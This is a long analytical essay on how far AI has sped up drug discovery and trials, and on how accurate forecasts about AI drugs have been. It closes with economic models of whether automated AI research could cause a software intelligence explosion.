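The same argument could also explain Eroom's law. When a laboratory model predicts patients' responses well, researchers use it to find good drugs, the disease becomes treatable, and companies move on to other diseases. High blood pressure has many cheap and effective drugs, while Alzheimer's disease, which animal models reproduce poorly, is still heavily researched. The average predictive validity of the models in use could therefore fall even as the equipment improves.

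Scannell and Bosley present this as a hypothesis, and it is hard to test. Companies rarely give patients the compounds that did badly in the laboratory, so nobody can measure most of these correlations directly. Under the model, AI could also produce very large gains, since a modest improvement in predictive validity would be worth more than a huge increase in speed. The debate in 2026 is largely about whether AI can deliver that improvement.

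### The 2026 debate over data

The review led by Andreas Bender, published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, calls the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited", according to Primack and Rychlewski. Shaywitz, a co-author, says the group asked why AI is visible everywhere in the drug industry except in the productivity statistics, echoing the economist Robert Solow's remark about computers. They mainly attribute this to problems with the data. A measurement in one type of cell at one dose may reveal little about a patient, and two laboratories can get different results from what looks like the same experiment. Pooling such results can produce a large dataset that is less informative than its size suggests.

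Bender had made a similar case in 2021, in an article also called *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. ImageNet, the collection of pictures behind early advances in computer vision, had 14 million images, while a standard list of drugs labelled for liver damage had 1,036 entries. The drug labels are also less certain than a label saying that a picture contains a cat, because whether a compound harms the liver depends on the dose, the species, the patient's age and what else the patient is taking.

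The review recommends judging a model by whether it improves decisions, such as which experiment to run or which drug to drop. Two models with the same overall accuracy can improve different decisions. One might be good at finding the few best compounds and the other at rejecting dangerous ones.

Derek Lowe is less sure that better data are within reach. Writing about the review, he said that "we don't know how to clean this stuff up" for machine learning, referring to the existing cell data, and that it may not be possible. Earlier, when Andy Grove, the former head of Intel, wanted drug makers to learn from the chip industry, Lowe replied that engineers built chips and know the rules that govern them, whereas biology evolved and nobody knows all its rules. Kazimi, who retells the exchange, thinks AI can still help researchers learn faster.

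Daphne Koller's main complaint is that researchers have measured too little human biology. Shaywitz reports her point that even a dataset of hundreds of millions of cells may cover only a few genetic changes in a few types of cell. Companies also concentrate on the biology they already trust. In 2024, about a quarter of all pairings of a drug with a target involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. The number of drugs in development had nearly doubled in a decade, while the number of new targets entering development each year had fallen sharply.

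Koller's company, insitro, is built on collecting the kind of data she says is missing, so she has a commercial interest in the argument. But the crowding can be counted and doesn't depend on her view of AI. She expects models of particular diseases to be enough, without researchers first having to understand all of biology. Shaywitz adds that human genetics, or a reliable pattern found by AI, might predict what works even before anyone can explain why.

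### Too many candidates?

Bruce Booth, a partner at Atlas Venture, the investment firm that co-founded Nimbus, argues in an October 2026 essay that AI will produce an abundance of drug candidates and make the industry's productivity worse for three to five years before it improves. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) summarises his argument. AI design works best on proteins and molecules like those in its training data, so companies use it to make more drugs for popular targets. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular. He expects shortages of toxicity-testing laboratories and manufacturing capacity, competition for trial patients, and many similar drugs that are no better than existing treatments.

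Booth cites as a precedent a 2001 report by Lehman Brothers and McKinsey, which predicted that the human genome would flood the industry with unproven targets and raise failure rates. The comparison is imperfect because sequencing produced too many unproven targets, while AI, on Booth's account, produces too many drugs for proven ones. Those drugs should fail less often in Phase II, so the crowding he describes could raise success rates and still lose investors money. Patients might benefit if the best of 100 similar drugs wins.

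There is some evidence that more drug candidates don't lead to more medicines. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers*, a company blog post, notes that the pipeline doubled while FDA approvals stayed at around 50 a year. The company expects development to limit new medicines more than discovery does. However, trials take so long that a larger pipeline might not raise approvals until years later.

Development has also slowed, only partly because of slow recruitment. Roland reports that total development time in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, and that companies also left longer gaps between trials. Success rates across the industry were the same as the year before. A drug that finished in 2025 had typically entered trials around 2015, so these figures are almost no evidence of what current AI can do. They do show how much time a company could save without any new biology, since planning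 and paperwork probably account for part of the gap between trials.

### Fifty to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10

The best-known case for a dramatic acceleration is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist. Amodei predicted that AI would bring the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. He has kept to the forecast since. Pearlman (2026), in *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?*, quotes him saying in August 2026 that it should be possible to cure most human disease in about 5 to 10 years.

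Amodei has in mind an AI system that does everything a biologist does, including designing experiments, directing people or robots to run them, and inventing new ways to measure. This is his answer to the objection that AI can analyse data but can't improve them. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as CRISPR gene editing or cheap DNA sequencing. He argues that if more and better researchers could find such tools ten times as often, most other progress would follow.

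He has three reasons for thinking talent is the limit. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries could have come years earlier, and many came from small projects that nobody expected to succeed. His main example is CRISPR. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. Most of these discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many teams could work on them at once.

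The CRISPR example only partly supports Amodei. Biologists first had to find out that the repeats belonged to a bacterial immune system, and then how that system cuts DNA. Each step required experiments that built on earlier results, and even a brilliant researcher in 1990 could not have skipped them. Amodei accepts that experiments take a minimum amount of time and often have to happen in sequence, which is why he predicts a tenfold acceleration and is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year.

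Amodei, Koller and Bender's group all think biology needs better measurements, but they disagree about whether a much more intelligent researcher could get them quickly. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, argues that his forecast requires much faster experiments and higher-quality data, even for research on single cells. Amodei's argument is strongest for instruments and cell experiments, which a laboratory can repeat within weeks, and weaker for diseases that take decades to develop in people.

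In *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, Greka (2026) thinks that predicting how human cells respond to any disease-causing change would greatly speed up the choice of targets. In tests by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, models of this kind had trouble beating simple addition, so such predictions are still a long way off.

### Could trials take a year?

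Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and the statistics support him. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit, a trial with two equal groups needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

patients in each group, where d is the size of the benefit divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 392 patients per group. A drug four times as effective needs only 25.

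However well a drug works, a company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Smaller trials also don't shorten the wait for a slow disease to progress.

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best example of how fast drug development can go. The FDA authorised the first two for emergency use in December 2020, about nine months after the first volunteers received a dose, although full approval took until August 2021 or later. Amodei thinks two months might have been enough. Pfizer's vaccine was about 95% effective, so its trial needed only 170 cases of the disease to show that it worked.

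Several conditions were unusual, though. The virus was spreading so fast that those 170 cases appeared within months among more than 43,000 participants. Governments paid for doses in advance, which let companies overlap trial phases and start manufacturing before they had results. Moderna settled its vaccine's genetic sequence within days of seeing the virus's genome, so nearly all the remaining time went on testing and production. The vaccines show that money and urgency can greatly shorten trials when the outcome appears quickly.

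In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that trials of better drugs might take one year. Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials, replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Results in rats that have had their ovaries removed predict human responses so well that 83.7% of Phase III trials for the disease succeed, compared with an average of 57.8%. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development. Researchers have to wait for enough patients to break bones, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

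The example shows that high predictive validity doesn't guarantee quick or cheap trials. Teslo argues that trial costs are the main reason for the lack of investment, but this is less clear. Osteoporosis already has several effective drugs, some of them cheap generics, so a new one would struggle to earn its money back even if trials cost less. Scannell and Bosley would also expect this for a disease with a good animal model.

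### Better biomarkers and faster regulators

Companies could shorten such trials with a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. Bone density could serve as one for osteoporosis. Teslo illustrates the effect of surrogates with a 2015 study of cancer research. The FDA accepted them in about 92% of its approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment.

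AI could help researchers find biomarkers, biological signs that might serve as surrogates for the real outcome. Proving that a surrogate works is slower, because researchers have to follow patients until the outcome is known. Relying on an unproven surrogate can be dangerous. Suppressing irregular heartbeats once seemed a sensible surrogate for survival after a heart attack, so doctors gave patients drugs that did this, until a large trial found that the drugs increased deaths.

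Shaywitz, who worked on biomarkers at Merck, recalls how much evidence the company wanted before it would drop a drug because of a biomarker, and says regulators demand far more. Competitors can also use a biomarker once one company has paid for this evidence, so he suggests that public funders, disease foundations or groups of companies may have to pay. The effort to qualify bone density as a biomarker took 12 years, and Teslo blames scattered trial data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process more than the science. Amodei considers reliable biomarkers perhaps the most important requirement for drugs against ageing, which would otherwise need trials lasting decades.

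Regulators could also save time directly. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. In the United States, the FDA must also review the company's plans. Teslo reports that Australian trials start about twice as fast, though she relies on informal interviews with people in the industry. She wants the United States to adopt a similar system for most Phase I trials, partly because AI models need more data from people.

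Regulatory reform alone would have a modest effect. If the FDA reviewed every finished application instantly, development would take 11.6 years instead of 13, a 1.1-fold speed-up, because review takes 1.4 years in the data from Sertkaya and colleagues. Reform would help more if it led to shorter trials. Investors disagree about how much AI and reform could achieve together. Primack and Rychlewski quote Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners, who expects better data and faster regulation to fundamentally disrupt the industry. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital fears that AI will handle paperwork and statistics but not the hard work of enrolling patients at hundreds of sites.

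### Simulated trials

Some companies hope to predict trial results on a computer. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, simulates patients who match a trial's entry criteria and models their response to the drug. In July 2026 it predicted that del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, would have an insignificant benefit. Novartis's chief executive had forecast peak sales of $5 billion a year. The late-stage trial missed its goal in September, and Novartis's shares fell 11%.

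BioinvestGPT shared its forecasts for several trials with Reuters before the results were known, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (2026). Five of the first six forecasts were correct, including the success of intismeran in melanoma and the failure of Novo Nordisk's heart drug ziltivekimab. Most claims about AI drug discovery have not had a prospective test like this one, and the fall in Novartis's shares shows that investors had not expected the del-desiran result.

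Six forecasts are very few. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five right 11% of the time, and an analyst who normally forecasts 70% of trials correctly would do so 42% of the time. Some of the forecasts may also have been easy, since intismeran, for example, had already done well in Phase IIb.

An imperfect forecast can still be valuable. Suppose a simulation correctly identified 80% of the drugs that would pass Phase II and 80% of those that would fail. Of 100 drugs entering that phase, 28 would normally pass. If a company tested only the 37 or so that the simulation predicted would pass, about 22 would do so, raising the success rate from 28% to 61%. The company would also unknowingly abandon five or six drugs that would have passed.

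Sceptics doubt that simulations can become this accurate soon. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* argues that AI can't simulate the course of a disease that nobody has fully recorded in a living body. Biologists have nothing comparable to the equations weather forecasters use for the atmosphere. But a simulation might predict a trial's result without modelling the whole body, by learning from earlier trials of similar drugs. It would then probably work worst for new targets, where companies most need help.

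### Claims that can be tested soon

Companies could test simulated trials much better within a year or two by publishing a probability of success for every large trial before its results. If 80% of fifty forecasts were correct, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy would be about 66% to 90%. That would show that the simulations beat guessing, but not that they beat a skilled analyst who is right 70% of the time, so analysts should forecast the same trials.

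Regulatory reform should also produce early evidence. According to KSL, US health regulators announced several initiatives around the end of September 2026 to speed up trials. If they work, the time from a company's application to its first dosed patient should start to shorten within a couple of years. IQVIA's annual figures on enrolment and the gaps between trials would then show whether the rest of the process was getting faster too. Booth's prediction will take longer to check. If he is right, spending per approved drug should keep rising until sometime between 2029 and 2031 and then begin to fall.

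If one ordinary drug went from first human dose to full approval in a year, it would show that Amodei's timetable is possible, though not that it is typical. The best candidates would be drugs with large effects on diseases that change quickly. His broader forecast can't be proved wrong before the early 2030s. Any effect of AI on Phase II success will also take years to establish, because that requires results from well over 100 drugs.

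## How accurate have forecasts about AI drugs been?

The heads of AI drug companies have mostly been too optimistic. Their best-known forecasts that have come due were all wrong, because drugs took longer to reach trials or patients than they expected. People who forecast AI's progress in mathematics were too pessimistic, some of them by ten years. Forecasters tend to expect results too soon when those results depend on slow experiments and too late when a computer can check the answer, but there are important exceptions.

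### Isomorphic Labs' first trial

Demis Hassabis, who runs both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, has forecast the date of Isomorphic's first human trial several times. Around 2023, Dunn asked him what success would look like in three to five years (*DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis unveils his vision for Isomorphic and AI’s future*). Hassabis said the company's most advanced drug "should be in clinical trials by then", meaning between 2026 and 2028. In early 2024 he expected AI-designed drugs in the clinic "in the next couple of years", according to City AM's *AI will design drugs in the next couple of years*. Taken literally, that had already happened, since DSP-1181 entered a trial in 2020.

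Hassabis was more specific at Davos in January 2025, where he said that human trials of Isomorphic's drugs would "hopefully" be under way by the end of the year and that this was "the plan" (Bloomberg, *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year*, 2025). In July, Colin Murdoch, then the company's president, said it was preparing for human trials (Nolan, *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*, 2025). None began that year. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis moved the date to the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*, 2026).

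In May 2026 he gave a different explanation, saying that he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical trials, which had begun (Quartz, 2026). Murdoch had also been talking about human trials, which makes a slip less likely, though still possible.

The new date looks doubtful too. In early November Isomorphic's current president, Max Jaderberg, said its drugs were still in preclinical work (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*). Two weeks later the company announced $5 billion of new funding and positive preclinical results (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The announcement didn't include the name of the first drug or a date for giving it to people (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*).

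The simplest way to score a dated forecast is by its slippage:

slippage = actual date − predicted date

If a predicted event still hasn't happened, counting to today's date gives the minimum delay. By early December 2026, the Davos forecast was at least 11 months late. Hassabis had expected a wait of only 11 months, so the actual wait was already twice as long.

A one-year delay is normal in drug development, and starting a trial on time with a poor molecule would be worse. Isomorphic's delay also did little to deter investors, who put in $2.1 billion in May and more than twice that in November. Chief executives have little reason to forecast cautiously if they expect investors to forgive a missed date.

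### Recursion's 100 drugs

*Startup Aims to Develop 100 Drugs in 10 Years*, published by Drug Discovery and Development in December 2014, reported that goal for Recursion's founders. Chris Gibson, the chief executive, still cited "our goal of 100 treatments by 2025" in Recursion's press release *Medicinal Chemistry Leaders Drs. Phil Carpino and Mike Genin Form New Chemistry* (2018). Recursion has no approved drugs. After its cuts in May 2025, it had six active programmes, none in late-stage trials, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

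Industry success rates would have shown how unlikely the goal was. Even at 14.3%, the highest of them, 100 approvals would require about 700 drugs in trials. Gibson set a much more modest standard for his own staff, telling them that if 80% of Recursion's drugs failed in trials, the company would be doing twice as well as the industry average (Fortune, 2025). At that 20% success rate, Recursion would still have needed 500 drugs in trials to reach 100 approvals.

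Gibson stepped down in November 2025. He later called the promise a "maximalist bet" that was wrong "not in direction, but in timeline", according to Fierce Biotech's *After a decade of hype, Najat Khan is bringing Recursion back down*. His description is generous, because a forecast is late only if the event eventually happens. Recursion has had no approvals after 12 years, so there is no way to estimate when it might reach 100.

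### Exscientia and Insilico

Around 2023, Andrew Hopkins of Exscientia told Pharmaceutical Executive that all new drugs would be designed and developed "with the help of AI" within the decade. That could come true almost automatically if "help" includes any statistical software. In the same interview, he predicted that all drugs would be "discovered and developed using AI by 2030", which was already close to impossible. Drugs now take nine or ten years to get from the first human trial to approval, so most of those approved in 2030 will have entered trials around 2020 or 2021, when very few AI-designed molecules had done so.

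Alex Zhavoronkov, the head of Insilico Medicine, made a more careful forecast in May 2025. He said he would be surprised if a drug conceived entirely by AI did not go on sale within five to six years, according to TechCentral's *First AI-generated drugs could go on sale by 2030* (2025). Patchen's *Insilico CEO Alex Zhavoronkov Discusses AI Drug Discovery* quotes a weaker version, that he "wouldn't be surprised" by an approval within five years. The first version implies a probability of perhaps 80% or more, while the second would be reasonable even if he thought the probability was 25%.

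Rentosertib could still meet the stronger forecast. Its Phase III results are due in October 2029, and a review of about a year would put approval in late 2030, a few months before the deadline. But at Chancellor's rates, a drug in Phase III has about a 50% chance of approval, even without delays. No other drug with both an AI-chosen target and an AI-designed molecule is as far along, so Zhavoronkov was probably overconfident.

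Rentosertib is also a good test of how much time AI saves overall. Zhavoronkov said in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) that Insilico identified the drug's target at the end of 2019. If it were approved in late 2030, the process would have taken 11 years, compared with roughly 13 for an ordinary drug. The often-quoted 18 months covers only the time before Insilico had a drug candidate.

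### Estimates of time saved and drugs to come

Companies' claims about the early stages have held up better. Recursion says it takes about 17 months to reach a candidate, compared with 42 for the industry, and makes about 330 compounds instead of 2,500, according to MarketBeat (2026). Hopkins gave Exscientia's figures as about one year and 250 compounds, compared with an industry norm of four to five years and 2,500 to 5,000 compounds. The two companies use different industry figures, and a slower industry makes the saving look bigger. CAS's count of 350 compounds for DSP-1181 suggests the low compound numbers are at least realistic. Recursion's claimed saving of 25 months is about a sixth of a 13-year project.

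Hassabis's forecasts of time saved are harder to score because he changes the baseline. In January 2025 he talked about cutting discovery from a decade or more to "weeks or months", but that decade includes trials as well as discovery. In September he said he would like discovery to take months instead of years "in the next couple of years", or by about September 2027, according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025).

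Banks and consultancies prefer to forecast totals. In 2022 Morgan Stanley estimated that modest improvements from AI could produce 50 additional new therapies over ten years, worth more than $50 billion. Haque and Sai-Palm counted 117 AI-enabled drugs in trials. If 14.3% of them won approval, that would be about 17 drugs, and few drugs that enter trials after 2026 will finish them by 2032, when the forecast period ends. However, the bank also counted ordinary drugs that succeed because AI improved some step in their development, and nobody can say how many of those there will be.

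In early 2023 the research firm Gartner forecast that by 2025 companies would use generative AI to discover more than 30% of new drugs and materials. For drugs, the forecast was far too high if "new" means newly approved, and it can't be checked if "new" includes early candidates, because there is no agreed count of those. Dubach's *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* cites McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could be worth $60–110 billion a year to the drug industry, but that estimate can't be scored because it has no target date.

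| Forecast | Made | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion: 100 drugs in 10 years | 2014 | end of 2024 | Missed; none approved |
| Recursion: 100 treatments | 2018 | 2025 | Missed; none approved |
| Morgan Stanley: 50 additional therapies | 2022 | 2032 | Open, and hard to score |
| Gartner: AI discovers over 30% of new drugs and materials | 2023 | 2025 | Missed if it means approved drugs |
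| Hassabis: most advanced drug in trials | about 2023 | 2026–28 | Open |
| Hopkins: AI used to discover and develop all drugs | about 2023 | 2030 | Open; unlikely on a strict reading |
| Hassabis: first drugs in trials | January 2025 | end of 2025 | Missed by at least 11 months |
| Zhavoronkov: first drug conceived entirely by AI on sale | May 2025 | 2030–31 | Open; roughly even odds |
| Hassabis: discovery takes months | September 2025 | about September 2027 | Open |
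| Hassabis: first drugs in trials | January 2026 | end of 2026 | Under a month left; no trial announced |

### Are these the right forecasts to score?

These forecasts are not a representative sample, because journalists quote bold predictions and later return to the ones that failed. A manager who privately expected a trial to start in 2027 never appears in such a table. The boldest forecasts would look too optimistic even if the average person in the industry had been exactly right. Enthusiasm about computers in drug design is also much older than these companies. In October 1981, Fortune's cover featured a drug that Merck had designed on a computer, with the words "The Next Industrial Revolution".

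Some sceptics did well, including Derek Lowe and BioCentury, who expressed early doubts about DSP-1181. But Peter Coveney, a computational scientist, overstated the case when he told Science Friday that ten years after BenevolentAI's first claims, nothing on the market could be attributed "in any way directly to AI". BenevolentAI itself had proposed using baricitinib against COVID-19, and that use was later approved.

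Forecasting platforms avoid some of these problems because they collect probabilities from many people and fix the rules before the outcome is known. Forecasts of the first approval of an AI-discovered drug would still depend heavily on the definition of "AI-discovered". Two people who agreed about every drug in development could give very different answers if they used different definitions. Zasocitinib could settle the question in March 2027 if AI only has to have helped with the molecule, but the question will probably stay open until about 2030 if AI must have chosen the target and designed the molecule.

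### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict AI's scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. They had not expected a score that high until about 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with specialists and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster expected an AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025, about ten years earlier than the superforecasters' forecast and five years earlier than the specialists'.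 AI proofs in 2026 have gone well beyond olympiad problems.

These forecasters also gave probabilities, which allow a better score than slippage. The Brier score is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability a forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025, which scores (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95, close to the worst possible. The specialists gave 8.6% and scored 0.84.

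Suppose three people had forecast at the start of 2025 that Isomorphic would start a trial by the end of the year and that AI would win olympiad gold. Only the second happened.

| Forecaster | Isomorphic trial | Olympiad gold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 80% | 80% | (0.64 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.34 |
| Sceptic | 10% | 10% | (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41 |
| Someone who treats the two differently | 20% | 60% | (0.04 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.10 |

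The enthusiast and the sceptic would both have done better by answering 50% to both questions. Two questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the example shows why a general attitude to AI is a poor basis for particular forecasts.

### Why are some forecasts early and others late?

A plausible explanation is that forecasters expect results too early when the results depend on patients and too late when a computer can check the answer. A model can attempt thousands of mathematical problems overnight and learn from the ones it gets right, while Recursion had to wait years to find out whether a single drug worked.

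Isomorphic doesn't quite fit this explanation, because it missed its date before any patient was involved. The explanation works better if it covers all slow physical work, including making molecules and testing them in animals. The 2022 tournament supports this broader version, because the forecasters who underestimated AI overestimated how quickly green hydrogen would get cheaper and how quickly machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air would spread.

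There are also exceptions on both sides:

- In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer can check a chess game instantly, but the forecast was about 30 years too early.
- One of Steinhardt's four benchmarks tested whether image models could resist deliberate attempts to fool them. A computer scores that test too, yet progress was slower than the forecasters expected.
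- In spring 2020 many vaccine specialists thought 12 to 18 months was too optimistic for a COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA authorised one 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, although the result depended on tens of thousands of volunteers.

Quick checking therefore isn't enough if nobody has a method that works, as with chess in 1957. Slow testing can also speed up, as it did in the pandemic.

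Motives are another possible explanation. Most of the drug forecasts came from executives who were raising money, while the mathematics forecasts came from people trying to be accurate. The hydrogen result suggests that motives don't explain everything, since those forecasters had nothing to sell. Still, the gap between Recursion's promise and the olympiad forecasts shouldn't be attributed entirely to the difficulty of biology.

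The executives largely ignored decades of fairly stable statistics on drug development. Forecasters of AI in mathematics probably relied too much on past progress just as it was speeding up. A base rate is most useful when the process that produced it hasn't changed much, and clinical trials still haven't.

### How to read the next announcement

Five questions help separate the evidence in an announcement from the publicity. They can be applied, for example, to Recursion's 2026 report that REC-1245, a cancer drug that makes cells destroy a protein called RBM39, had reached its target and caused no side effects severe enough to limit the dose.

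1. **What did AI do?** Najat Khan, Gibson's successor, told Fierce Biotech that Recursion went from the idea about the target to the tests needed for human trials in 18 months. That is a claim about both target and molecule, so success in patients would be good evidence for the platform.
2. **Was the target new?** The article describes RBM39 as never drugged before. But in 2017 researchers found that indisulam, an older cancer drug already tested in patients, works by making cells destroy RBM39. The target is unusual, but people have taken a drug that acts on it.
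3. **Which endpoint did the drug meet?** The results concern safety and whether the drug reached its target, not whether tumours shrank. Khan also expected to need two or three more dose increases to reach the levels that shrank tumours in mice. A lack of severe side effects means less at doses that may be too low to work.
4. **Who repeated it?** The figures come from the company's own trial, and nobody else has repeated it. That is normal for a new drug in Phase I, but it is a reason to wait for the full data.
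5. **What does the base rate say?** Combining the recent cancer rates for Phases I and II with Chancellor's rates for the later stages gives about a 4% chance of approval at the start of trials. Passing Phase I would raise it to about 10%.

If an announcement includes a forecast, readers should write down the exact event, the date and a probability before the outcome is known. Companies could help by publishing their own probabilities. Insilico Medicine says it uses software called inClinico to predict how its rentosertib programme will do in trials, so it could publish the probability of success now for others to score in 2029.

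Eli Lilly and Novartis signed deals with Isomorphic worth up to about $2.9 billion, but they paid only $82.5 million upfront, or about 3%, according to Dubach's figures. The rest depends mostly on results that Isomorphic hasn't yet produced, and the partners would pay the full amount only if nearly everything worked. Drug makers often structure deals this way, so the small upfront payment doesn't mean that the partners expect failure.

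## Does the drug record tell us anything about an intelligence explosion?

The drug record is very weak evidence about whether AI will rapidly improve itself, because drug developers have to test their ideas in patients, while AI researchers test theirs on computers. It is better evidence about whether AI will rapidly transform medicine, since new treatments would still have to be tested in patients. Drug companies' exaggerated announcements are a reason to check what AI laboratories report about how much AI is speeding up their research. But when outside evaluators examined one leading laboratory in 2026, their estimate of the speedup was consistent with the company's public statements.

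### How AI could speed up its own development

Most of the debate is about software. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what would happen if AI could do all AI research. AI systems would find better algorithms, which would produce better AI systems, which would find still better algorithms, and this could continue without any new chips. Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

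Good ideas also get harder to find, and this could stop the process. Whether it does depends on a number economists call r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is how many times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling software quality also doubles the effective number of researchers. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

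Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a simple model from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality and E is research labour. A higher λ means extra labour helps more, and a higher β means new ideas get harder to find more quickly. With full automation, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

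The table shows what this means if β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Fifth doubling | First five doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 10 months | 36 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 4.5 months | 22.5 months |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 1.5 months | 14 months |

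Nobody knows the value of r. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for three areas of AI research in 2025 and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that at these values AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation, if nothing else got in the way. But the 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade. The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power, and some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to research may have come from the extra chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training. In any case, r must eventually fall below 1, because computers have physical limits.

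Eroom's law is weak evidence for a low r in AI. Drug development is one of the fields in which each advance has needed more and more research, but returns differ greatly between fields, and part of the decline in medicine has causes that AI research doesn't share, such as competition from cheap older drugs. Even a rough estimate of r for AI software is more useful than one borrowed from medicine.

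### Would a shortage of computing power stop it?

To find out whether an idea improves AI, researchers usually have to train a model with it, which takes computing power. A million automated researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results, much as a drug company with a million chemists would still have to wait for clinical trials.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate how well extra research labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for the output of research with labour L and compute K, giving both equal weight, is

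output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

Suppose automation multiplies research labour by 100 and the amount of compute stays the same.

| σ | Research output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the basic version, compute and labour were strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion. In the other, which assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the elasticity of substitution (σ) was close to zero, so a shortage could prevent one. They had limited data on wages and research compute, and they would like to see randomised trials that measure σ directly.

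Eth and Davidson had already answered part of this objection. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so the same chips could run more of them as progress continued. Chan and colleagues point out that this doesn't help in the pessimistic version, because better algorithms also improve the frontier models that experiments have to keep up with. A more promising reply is that small experiments may be enough, since researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. But some ideas show their value only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of compute than with a little.

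Training a frontier model can also take three months or more. Companies can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how far they can improve a model this way.

Later economic models haven't settled the dispute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how a shortage of human labour or compute could weaken the feedback loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only the conditions under which AI can replace human thinking, and leaves compute bottlenecks to future research.

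Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, has published arguments on both sides. Ho, who works there, and Whitfill concluded that resolving the debate requires experiments more than further theory. In March 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then also at Epoch, were more sceptical. They argued that research depends heavily on experiments and equipment as well as thinking, and that AI able to do all of a researcher's job could do most other jobs too. They therefore expected most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary work, and disagreed with executives such as Amodei and Hassabis who emphasise scientific breakthroughs.

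Forethought is more confident that an intelligence explosion could happen, but its forecasts are less extreme than the term suggests. Its researchers guess that a software explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same time.

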